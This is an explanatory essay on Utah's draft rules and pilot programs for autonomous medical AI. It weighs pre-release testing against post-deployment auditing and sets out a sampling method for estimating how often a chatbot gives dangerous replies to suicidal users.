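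Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill that Utah published on 24 November and may soon pass into law. The bill defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient. Reviews after the fact don't meet that definition, however many cases they cover. The draft puts systems that work without such review in a separate category but doesn't ban them.

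The state will also need people to supervise the pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. The state has also asked its Medical Licensing Board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. If each proposal needed 500 physician reviews, the 20,000 reviews would take more than 3,300 hours. The companies would pay for most of the reviews, but the state would have to check the companies' work.

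### Whether users should bear the risk

The main objection to auditing after deployment is that users are harmed before anyone finds the problem. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, complains that in several pilots human review becomes episodic instead of continuous. The objection is weakest in the first stage, when a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, and strongest in the last, when ten or twenty errors may happen before a reviewer sees one.

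One argument for auditing after deployment is that tests before release miss much of what happens in real use. Handler cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, only 5 percent of which used real patient data. Other studies found that models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or deal with incomplete information. A longer test that gave models all the information upfront wouldn't have found those weaknesses, so delaying a release doesn't necessarily protect anyone.

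Both arguments are right, but about different products. Auditing after deployment works well when a physician can hold back a decision, mistakes show up quickly and patients recover from them. Acne creams mostly meet these conditions. The state applies a similar principle and is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would cause greater and less reversible harm. Such auditing is poorly suited to a chatbot that talks to suicidal users, because nobody can hold each reply for ten minutes and a mistake may be irreversible.

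For rare and serious dangers, combining usage records with expert ratings takes far fewer expert hours than a random audit. Suppose usage records show that 0.15 percent of conversations involve a suicidal user. If experts rate 30 replies to such users and find none dangerous, the rate of dangerous replies in those conversations is probably below 10 percent, which puts the rate across all conversations below 0.015 percent. To show the same thing with a random audit, experts would have to review 20,000 conversations and find no such failures.

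The 30 replies can come from a test before release, so experts can find a dangerous reply without any user having received it. The estimate depends on the 0.15 percent figure being accurate and on the test messages resembling what suicidal people write. The company can learn both the percentage and how these users write from records of use. When the model changes, a physician can rate another 30 replies in five hours.
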